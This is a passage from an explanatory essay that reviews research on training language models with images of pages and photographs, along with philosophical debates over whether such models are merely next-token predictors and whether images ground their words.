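The loss is 0.23. If the true patch's similarity rises to 0.85 and the others stay the same, its probability rises to 0.89 and the loss falls to 0.12. Without the division by 0.07, the true patch in the table would get a probability of only 0.38, because cosine similarities differ too little for softmax to separate them.

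Always predicting the average patch would reduce a squared error somewhat, but it wouldn't work well here because the average doesn't distinguish the true patch from the others. The model also doesn't have to reproduce the exact pixels, only features that make this distinction.

The calculation is much like the text loss, with a softmax and the log probability of the right answer. But the candidates are vectors from a vision network instead of pieces of text, and they change with every batch. The researchers added this loss to the text loss with a weight of 0.1 and used the sum to update the language model, while keeping the vision network frozen.

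### Results on written questions

After the continued training, the researchers gave both versions the same instruction tuning and tested them on written questions. They report that the page version consistently did better than the text version across starting models and benchmarks.

The gains vary in size. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Qwen3.5 scored 77.84 as the base model, 76.24 with extracted text and 79.29 with page images. The page version beat the text version by 3.05 points, or about six questions, but slightly more than half of that lead comes from the text version falling below the base model. The page version beat the base model by 1.45 points, or about three questions. The gains were also small on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts.

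Another comparison from the same study includes a version that also had to reconstruct the pixels of each page. AIME is a mathematics competition for high school students.

| Continued training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 79.86 | 69.57 | 74.90 |
| Extracted text | 81.32 | 74.94 | 74.48 |
| Page images | 81.69 | 75.95 | 76.98 |
| Page images, with pixel reconstruction | 81.87 | 75.44 | 76.46 |

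On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, extracted text already produced most of the improvement over the base model. The results on AIME favor pages more clearly, but an AIME set has only 30 problems, so a lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem. (The researchers usually averaged AIME scores over 32 attempts. This reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but not the uncertainty that comes from having so few problems.)

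None of these differences is convincing on its own, because a second training run could easily change a GPQA score by a few questions. Their consistency across models is better evidence, though all the models were trained on the same kind of documents and evaluated on the same tests.

The comparison also lacks a version trained only on the 100 billion tokens of other text. The text version of Qwen3.5 did worse than its base model on GPQA, so something in its training probably hurt it slightly. If the cause was the extracted PDFs, a model trained without them might also have beaten the text version. Adding that model to the comparison would show how much of the lead comes from learning from pages and how much from avoiding bad text.

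Training the model to reconstruct the pixels hardly changed its scores, although training took about 1.4 times as long. Any benefit the model got from the pages therefore didn't depend on learning exactly how they looked.

### Writing as images

Earlier researchers had trained models on pictures of writing for reasons that had little to do with vision. In *Language Modelling with Pixels*, Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) wanted to get rid of the fixed vocabulary, which has too few entries to cover thousands of languages. Their model, PIXEL, receives text as a strip of pixels, 16 high and 8,464 wide, cut into 529 patches. During training, it reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches. The researchers trained it on roughly the same English text as BERT, then fine-tuned both models on other languages. When labeling parts of speech in English, PIXEL scored 96.7% and BERT 97.2%. In Coptic, PIXEL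 scored 96.0% and BERT 26.5%.

PIXEL had an advantage over BERT on Coptic because of how the text entered the model, not because it had learned anything about Egypt from pixels. BERT's vocabulary had no entry for about 94% of the Coptic tokens, so BERT received the same "unknown" symbol for all of them, while PIXEL could tell the words apart. *Uncertainty in Semantic Language Modeling with PIXELS* (2025) describes PIXEL as struggling on tasks that depend more on meaning, such as answering questions.

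A later version of PIXEL became more efficient by making its patches more like tokens. In the original, the same letters could fall at different positions within a patch, which produced many nearly identical patches. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) instead drew the text in pairs of characters. Their model with 22 million weights performed about as well as the original, which had 86 million.

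*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that uses page images to compress text. The model can write out more than ten times as many text tokens as the vision tokens it is given. This measures how well it recovers the words on a page, not whether training on pages improves its answers to other questions. The paper acknowledges that reading text back is not enough to validate the broader idea of compressing text as images.

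Some of that reading is guessing from context. If an image shows only part of a word clearly, a model that predicts language well can fill in the rest, often correctly if the text makes sense. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted the words and sentences on the pages so that their meaning no longer helped. DeepSeek-OCR's performance fell from about 90% to 20%. Traditional systems, which process a page in separate steps, were affected much less.

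The same thing could happen in the Shanghai experiment. When the next patch contains the end of a sentence, a model that can predict the words can also roughly predict what the patch will look like. The visual loss would then train the model to do something close to text prediction, except that it would predict features instead of words and cover several tokens at a time.

### What page images add to extracted text

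Extraction can introduce errors that matter a lot in science. If a program reads x² as x2, or puts a number in the wrong column of a table, the model learns something false. Extracted text also omits most of what a diagram shows. The page version could therefore have done better because its copy of each document was more accurate or more complete, even if processing it as an image had no advantage of its own.

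One way to separate these explanations is to give both versions exactly the same information, for example by generating the page images from clean text so that they can't contain anything the text lacks. *Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, includes a comparison with matched information. Its method, MAPLE, also trains a language model to predict pages, but it reconstructs the pixels and uses no contrastive loss. Across four mathematics benchmarks, MAPLE beat text training by up to 40.2% in relative terms, which would raise an average score of 10 to about 14.

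When the pages and the text carried the same information, that advantage disappeared. A model with 1.8 billion weights improved at about the same rate with either form, on both graduate and olympiad mathematics problems. Training on real PDF pages gave the highest final scores on both tests, but on the graduate problems, training on pages with matched information came close. Whatever else the real pages contained seems to have helped only a little there.

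These results suggest that turning text into pictures does little good by itself and that the benefit comes from information lost in text extraction. They come from one small model trained with a different loss function, so they may not apply fully to the July study. They also don't show which information mattered. A bad extraction loses exponents, the column layout of tables and drawings of molecules, but only the drawings show something other than writing.

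The Shanghai researchers found that the page version's advantage was largest on examples dense with figures, tables and equations, which fits the idea that page images preserve information lost in text extraction. But they found this pattern in multimodal tests, where the questions include images. A model trained on thousands of printed tables should be better at reading another one, so the pattern is weaker evidence about the text-only questions.

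They also checked, on 100 pages the model hadn't trained on, whether training on pages made its representations of a page's image and text more similar. The average cosine similarity between a page's image and its extracted text rose from 0.631 to 0.907. The share of pages that had the same nearest neighbor as images and as text rose from 14% to 31%, where chance would give about 1%. This is a substantial change, especially because the training never paired an image with its text. But the text is printed in the image, so the change could mostly reflect the model getting better at reading. In the MAPLE study, patches likewise moved closer to tokens for digits, operators and brackets, which are marks on the page.

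The models had a large head start in learning to read from page images. They already knew language from earlier training, and Qwen3.5 could already process images. Its vision network had been part of a vision-language model, so the features used as targets may already have represented words as well as shapes. Text training continued throughout, and instruction tuning afterward gave the model practice in answering in words. The researchers caution that their results show page images adding to language training, not replacing it.

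Shanghai AI Laboratory has since used the method in a much larger model, described in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026). That model's scores can't show what the page images contributed, because its developers changed many other things as well. They also filtered a separate set of documents by measuring the perplexity of each page's text with and without its figures, tables and equations, and kept only pages where these lowered the perplexity by enough. Decorative images and advertisements usually made little difference, which suggests that even in scientific documents, many pictures do not help much in predicting the words around them.

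### Images of writing and images of the world

A photograph of the girl on the beach shows the shape of the kite and the angle of the string, whether or not anyone has described them, while a picture of the printed sentence "The girl holds a kite" shows only five words. Changing the font would change the pixels but not what a model could learn about kites. A model trained on such pictures might learn that "kite" is likely to end the sentence, but it could also have learned that from text.

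Scientific pages fall between these cases. A microscope photograph shows part of the world. A graph shows a relationship that a table of numbers could also express, and an equation is writing, though its meaning depends on where the symbols are placed. The 20 billion visual tokens included all of these and a lot of plain prose, and the researchers compared the images as a whole with all the extracted text.

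Researchers could test whether the figures taught the models anything about the visible world by training one model on complete pages and another on the same pages with the figures covered. The writing and layout would be identical, much as the captions were in the October experiment with blank images. Training a third model on the intact figures, with the writing replaced by perfectly accurate text, would show how much the layout contributes.

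The Shanghai researchers leave open whether their method would work with ordinary photographs or video. Meta's results are not very encouraging, since natural images and video had almost no effect on how well its models predicted text. But Meta's models learned to generate images by flow matching, and nobody appears to have tried the contrastive loss on photographs in a comparably controlled test with written questions.

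## Whether "next-word predictor" still describes these models

Whether images improve a model's language is a question for experiments. Whether to go on calling the model a next-word predictor also depends on what people mean by the phrase. A tempting argument against it goes like this:

1. These models process images.
2. Images are not words.
3. So these models are not next-word predictors.
4. So they do more than predict.

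The premises are true of all the multimodal models described so far except those trained on pictures of printed pages, where the images are mostly words. Neither conclusion follows from the premises, although each may be true of some models for other reasons.

### From image input to "more than prediction"

"Next-word predictor" describes a model's training target and output, not its input. The term therefore still fits LLaVA, which uses photographs to predict text. It doesn't fit Chameleon and Emu3, because their developers also trained them to predict image codes.

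| Model | Takes in images | Predicts only text | Predicts one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | No | Yes | Yes |
| LLaVA, the models of Wu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transfusion, the models of Tong and colleagues | Yes | No | Only when writing text |

Apertus 1.5 moves from the third row to the second during its training.

For every row, showing that a model isn't a next-word predictor doesn't show that it does more than predict. When Transfusion makes a picture, it predicts the noise to remove instead of the next token. A program that estimates the chance of rain from satellite photographs only predicts, even though it takes in no words.

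Calling a model more than a next-word predictor could mean that it has learned more than word statistics, or that its developers trained it for something besides prediction. Both can be true, but image input is not evidence for either. LLaVA, for example, first learned to caption photographs without any change to its language model. Kimi K2.5's developers rewarded it for outlining objects accurately, which is a different objective from prediction, but developers also reward text-only models for solving mathematics problems.

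Replacing "word" with "token" solves part of the problem. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in September 2024 that large language models have little to do with language and are called that for historical reasons. He said they model streams of tokens, which could stand for pieces of text, image patches, sounds, actions or molecules. He suggested "autoregressive transformers" as a better name. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts each item from the ones before it.

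This describes Chameleon very well and explains why the ordinary text loss works on image codes. It doesn't fit LLaVA's image patches, which aren't discrete tokens, or Transfusion, which doesn't generate images in sequence. It is also only partly true that what tokens represent makes no difference to the network. The same calculations work on any token, but Meta's researchers improved text prediction by giving text and images separate feed-forward networks. A method that has little to do with language can still produce a model that depends heavily on language. In Meta's August study, adding text improved results on every group of visual tests, while adding images did little for text.

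### The word "just"

Most of the disagreement is about the claim that these models *just* predict the next token. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, defends a similar claim. When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan argues that the user has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. The model does the same thing when prompted about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed, even though that answer concerns a novel rather than the real world. Shanahan concludes that the model by itself doesn't believe either answer in the full sense of the word, because it has no way to check a statement against anything outside the text.

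Shanahan describes vision-language models as predicting how words will continue in the context of a given image. He argues that the image may not provide such a check, because most of these systems rely on a frozen model of which texts and images go together, and that relationship is "mere correlation". A system that says a picture shows a dog may be responding to a kennel, since kennels often appear alongside dogs.

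A model may learn to answer "dog" because it sees a kennel, but this risk doesn't show that the connection between its words and the things pictured can only be a correlation. A dog in front of the camera affects the photograph's pixels, and through them it can affect the model's answer. A researcher can test whether it does by removing the dog from the image, leaving the kennel, and checking whether the answer changes. Serra and colleagues did something similar inside Chameleon, where replacing one vector usually changed which animal the model named. A model that still answers "dog" when only the kennel is left has learned the wrong cue, which is a fault in that model and not a consequence of using images.

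Shanahan also imagines a system that makes statements about an image, checks them, and is then fine-tuned to avoid the false ones. He thinks it would perhaps be less problematic to say that such a system has beliefs. K2.5's training, which included rewards for outlining objects, comes fairly close to this setup.

Shanahan later objected to readers who took him to be dismissing the models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. He asks when it is appropriate to use words like "belief" for these systems, which he arranges in a hierarchy from the bare model through chatbots, models with visual input, and models that can use tools, to robots. Each step, including visual input, brings a system closer to the situations in which people learned to use such words.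 For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that later training can change what a model is for. They hold that a new use changes a thing's function only when combined with further development. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy, because its makers started selling it as one and altered it to make it better to play with. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers developed it to displace water and have hardly changed the basic product since, so on this view it is still a water displacer.

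Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people who call language models "just" next-word predictors already rely on this reasoning. They don't call a model just a number cruncher, although all it does is arithmetic, because its developers adjusted the arithmetic to predict tokens. Developers then adjust the arithmetic further so that the model answers questions or gives advice, so by the same standard the model is also a question answerer or an adviser.

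Shanahan had considered training on human preferences and thought it changed little. He imagines a controversial politician, Boris Frump. A model trained only on public text might continue "Boris Frump is a" with lavish praise or a crude insult. After training on human preferences, it might continue with "well-known politician". Shanahan describes the result as still a model of the distribution of human language, though a slightly skewed one. He considers it equivalent to a model trained on a collection to which the raters had added many texts of their own.

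The equivalence is sound but proves little, because any program that gives probabilities for the next token is the best possible predictor of the text it would write itself. The developers deliberately made the tuned model worse at predicting what the public writes about Frump. "Next-token predictor" still describes the form of its output, but the argument from Play-Doh better describes what the training was for. That argument doesn't depend on images, however. Answering questions about photographs became LLaVA's function because Liu and colleagues trained it to do so, and merely connecting a camera to a language model would be more like using WD-40 on a hinge.

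Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor leaves out things that need explaining. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers in the 1970s but can't describe how to whisk an egg. Having learned to predict text about baseball explains the first model's subject, but not how it gets from a question to the right pitcher. Explaining that requires knowing what associations the model has learned among many tokens.

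Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units that natural selection acts on. Critics of that view accept that organisms inherit genes but argue that biologists also have to study how genes work together in a whole organism. The comparison helps separate how a model assembles a sentence from how it has organized what it has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues try to strengthen it with a formal similarity between natural selection and reinforcement learning, in which successful responses become more common. But in pretraining, the model learns from the correct token whether or not it would have produced that token, so the similarity applies better to later stages of training.

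Lin considers the whole deployed system. When a program carries out the actions a model writes and returns the results as new input, the model's next-token predictions can control what the system does. Lin also describes two medical trials. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with only conventional resources, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up with the same cases, the doctor and the AI made separate assessments, which the AI then combined. These doctors reached 82–85% accuracy, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the redesigned workflow, not to a change in the model.

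Shanahan would have little reason to disagree with Lin, since he also distinguishes the core model from the system around it. They differ mostly in emphasis, with Shanahan warning against describing the core model as if it were a person and Lin against judging the whole system by it. Neither point establishes what the core model has learned.

### What a text-only model can learn

van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, objects to Shanahan's account on this point. Researchers have found that language models group words into nested phrases, so that "of the Netherlands" belongs with "the capital city", although nothing in the training asks for this. Their word vectors also reflect relationships between concepts in ways that match human judgments. van Dijk argues that one can't reduce these representations to the training data or the objective, and adds that this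 doesn't require the model to "really" understand anything.

Text-only models learn some things about space and color. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters and showed language models a few examples of words such as "left" and "north" paired with positions. GPT-3 could apply what it learned to new grids, including rotated ones, but smaller models couldn't. Given some color names with their red, green and blue values, GPT-3 could also estimate the values for other names. In another study, researchers recovered the approximate locations of cities from language models' internal vectors, with better results from larger models.

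A clearer case comes from the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the color of pieces already on the board. The network OthelloGPT trained only on lists of moves, which record where each player put a piece but don't directly record what color every piece is now. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) reports that researchers could nevertheless read the full state of the board from the network's internal vectors with more than 99% accuracy.

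In The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, gives two reasons not to generalize from this. First, the moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, whereas no amount of text determines the physical world. Second, OthelloGPT seems to have learned shortcuts that don't hold in every game, such as treating square B4 as empty if the token for B4 doesn't come before the one for A4. A model with many such shortcuts can predict moves very well without having learned the rules of the game.

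Both points limit what OthelloGPT shows about models trained on ordinary text. But even if the network relies on shortcuts, those shortcuts concern the contents of board squares, which are not tokens. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce representations of something other than tokens, without any images. It is a mistake to infer from the term "next-word predictor" that a text-only model has learned only which words follow which. The argument about images rests on the same mistake of inferring what a model has learned from a description of its training.

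### Whether images connect words to the world

A model may represent positions or colors in a useful arrangement without its representations being *about* positions or colors. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate. In their view, a model can't learn this relation from its training data because the data contain the language but not the intentions.

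Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of the speakers. They argue that it would fail if someone asked how to build a catapult for coconuts, because it has no experience of coconuts.

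That prediction hasn't held up very well for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to this sort of question. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) offers one reason why by asking what would happen if the octopus had also read twenty years of the world's internet traffic, which contains a good deal about coconuts and catapults. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on whether the octopus fails. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that argument if "meaning" refers to a relation between language and something outside it, but points out that the argument doesn't work for other definitions researchers use.

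The argument in *Climbing towards NLU* doesn't cover models trained on images. The paper defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, and a model that predicts captions from photographs can also learn from the photographs. This removes one reason to think the model can't learn meaning, but it doesn't show that the model has learned any. Photographs may not even supply what was missing, because Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of what someone intends to communicate. A picture of a girl with a kite shows the girl and the kite, but not whether the person who wrote "The girl holds a kite" was a proud parent or was trying to sell kites.

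*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) takes up the same question in terms of probability, examining how much any system can infer about what speakers mean from the distribution of their words. It calls the octopus argument prescient because the most capable models no longer train on text alone. That change only weakly supports the argument. Developers also add images because customers want to ask about pictures, and the controlled experiments of 2026 found that images had almost no effect on predicting ordinary text.

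Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with both the octopus argument and the common assumption that training on images solves the problem. They distinguish five things researchers mean by "grounding". The examples with kites are new.

| Kind of grounding | What it would mean for "kite" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The model's representation of "kite" refers to actual kites |
| Sensorimotor | It connects to representations of how a kite looks or how the string pulls |
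| Relational | It connects to representations of words such as "string" and "wind" |
| Communicative | Two speakers make sure they mean the same kite |
| Epistemic | It connects to stored facts about kites, as in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. Other kinds of grounding connect it to more representations, without explaining how any of those came to be about anything. Images provide sensorimotor grounding, but inside the model a picture of a kite is also a set of numbers, so how it comes to be about a kite still needs explaining.

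Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network trains on recordings from millions of people by predicting each few-second clip from the clips before it. Its data would be far richer than any text, and they expect it to learn much more about the structure of the world. But like a language model, it would learn from recordings that people had produced and would never interact with the world itself. They regard the difference between this network and a language model as a matter of degree.

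On their account, referential grounding has two requirements. The first is that a representation must carry information about a thing because of a causal connection to it. The connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, who learned it from others in turn. Text connects a language model to uranium in a similar way.

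The second requirement is a history of learning or selection that gives the representation a function, so that it can be wrong. Predicting the right token isn't enough, because a model can do that perfectly and still write something false. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when developers train a model to give answers that human raters judge truthful, producing true statements becomes part of its function, so a text-only model can meet both requirements. They deny that CLIP can, because nothing in its training on captions gave it the function of being right about the world. They conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

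The argument about necessity depends on what the raters reward. If they approve of answers that merely sound true, the model's function may be to sound true. Coelho Mollo and Millière anticipate this objection, arguing that a representation can often be wrong and still have the function of being right, as when a prey animal reacts to many predators that aren't there. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether training gave the model the function of being right or of sounding true. Rewards that a program can check, such as those for correct mathematics or for outlining an object, leave less doubt.

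Their treatment of CLIP is less convincing. They suggest that a model trained only to predict game moves might acquire the job of predicting *legal* moves, because learning the rules is the most efficient way to reduce its errors. By the same reasoning, CLIP should be able to acquire the job of detecting kites, because detecting them is an efficient way to match photographs with captions that mention kites. It could then be wrong about whether a photograph shows a kite.

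Even so, their conclusion that images aren't sufficient looks right. Amariucai and Warstadt's models trained on images but didn't even learn to match photographs with captions, so they lacked sensorimotor grounding too. A body doesn't guarantee reference either. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break requests, such as fetching an apple, into simple steps. The language model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with the apple doesn't help ground the model's words.

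Today's assistants may meet both requirements, whether or not CLIP does. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and are more often part of systems that use tools. In 2023 they had already accepted that multimodal models could be grounded if developers trained them for truthfulness in the same way.

Critics object that this kind of grounding is too weak to matter. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language, a question that Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, reserves the term for living things, which encounter the world as something that matters to them. By that standard, neither photographs nor a robot's camera could ever ground a language model.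 By contrast, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the statistics of text can already encode grounding implicitly, since models trained on different kinds of data develop similar structures. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think similar structure is enough, because one can find some mapping between almost any two sets of things. These authors disagree about what counts as grounding, so even complete agreement on a model's measurements might not settle whether its words are grounded.

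### Predicting states instead of tokens

Other critics focus less on reference than on what a system can do in the physical world. Spiegel argues that some problems, such as untying a knot or washing dishes, can't be reduced to manipulating symbols, and that a language model may not need to understand what its symbols describe. Most people reject "The fridge is in the apple" because they know how big fridges are. A model could instead learn a specific rule that "the apple" can precede "is in the fridge" but "the fridge" can't precede "is in the apple". With enough text, it could learn such rules for an enormous number of phrases.

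Spiegel doesn't expect adding images to fix this. He objects that developers usually build a separate component for each kind of data and then join the components' outputs in a shared vector space. One picture can match many descriptions, and one instruction can match many movements, so pushing matching items toward the same vector loses much of what relates them. Newer systems don't force such close matches, but Spiegel argues that they still depend on separate decoders to fill in the details, so no single part of the system holds the whole concept. He would prefer a system that learns by acting in an environment, with one perceptual process for text, images and video.

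These objections apply better to CLIP and systems built around it than to Chameleon or the models of Wu and colleagues, which process text and images in one network. Spiegel could respond that using one network hasn't produced unified concepts, and some evidence supports him. Chameleon's image and text vectors stayed in separate clusters, and Meta's models could learn a color from describing pictures without being able to draw it. But these results are about particular models and don't show that combining kinds of data must fail. In the October experiment, real images also gave the largest model an advantage on some written problems that involve tracking an arrangement, though those problems are much easier than washing dishes.

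Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the training target itself. As Dubois summarizes LeCun's 2022 position paper, models that predict tokens cannot develop the structured representations needed for planning, and researchers should replace them with models that predict abstract states. LeCun's proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, describe it as predicting future representations instead of reconstructing observations. In a simple version, the loss is

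L = ‖P(E(x_t), a_t) − E(x_(t+1))‖²

Here x_t is what the system observes now, a_t is an action, E is an encoder that turns an observation into a vector, and P is the network that predicts the next vector. For a video of the girl on the beach, the action might be a pull on the string. The model could predict that the kite will rise without predicting the shape of every wave behind it, because the encoder can leave the waves out. (Without some safeguard, the encoder could leave everything out. If it gave every observation the same vector, the loss would be zero.)

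Predicting representations is more attractive for video than for text, because nobody can list every possible next frame and divide the probability among them. Cui and colleagues found in their experiments that this approach was more robust when observations were unpredictable and when planning tasks were difficult. In their theory, the number of dimensions in the representation governs a trade-off between how much it can capture and how much data it takes to learn.

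Dubois replies that LeCun's contrast is too sharp, because a language model is already a special case of a world model. A world model has states, actions and a rule for how actions change states. In a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is choosing a token, and the rule is to add that token to the end:

"The girl holds a" + "kite" → "The girl holds a kite"

This is correct as a definition but doesn't show much. The world consists entirely of text, and its only rule is that the text gets longer. Dubois acknowledges that this rule is trivial and that everything interesting lies in how the model chooses the token.

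His better argument is that LeCun confuses the model's interface with its representation. OthelloGPT takes in and outputs tokens, but its internal vectors also represent a board. This is a good reply to the claim that predicting tokens *cannot* produce representations of states. It doesn't show that predicting tokens is an efficient way to learn about the physical world, and Spiegel's objections to generalizing from Othello still apply.

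Dubois also describes a series of intermediate designs. The first predicts several future tokens at once, the next a summary of the text to come, the third the model's own next internal state, and the last the next state of an environment after an action. The early steps can use ordinary text, of which developers have about 10 trillion tokens. The last step needs records of what someone observed, what they did and what they observed next, and Dubois estimates that only about a billion of these exist. He calls the path continuous, but writes that the two main practical advantages of language models, plentiful data and a well-suited architecture, disappear at the last step. He therefore partly concedes LeCun's point that reaching that step requires something substantially new.

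Models trained on images are hard to place in this series. The Shanghai researchers' models learned to predict abstract features but not the effects of actions. Tong and colleagues' models learned to predict the effects of movements, but they predicted them as pictures. LeCun's design predicts the effects of actions as abstract features.
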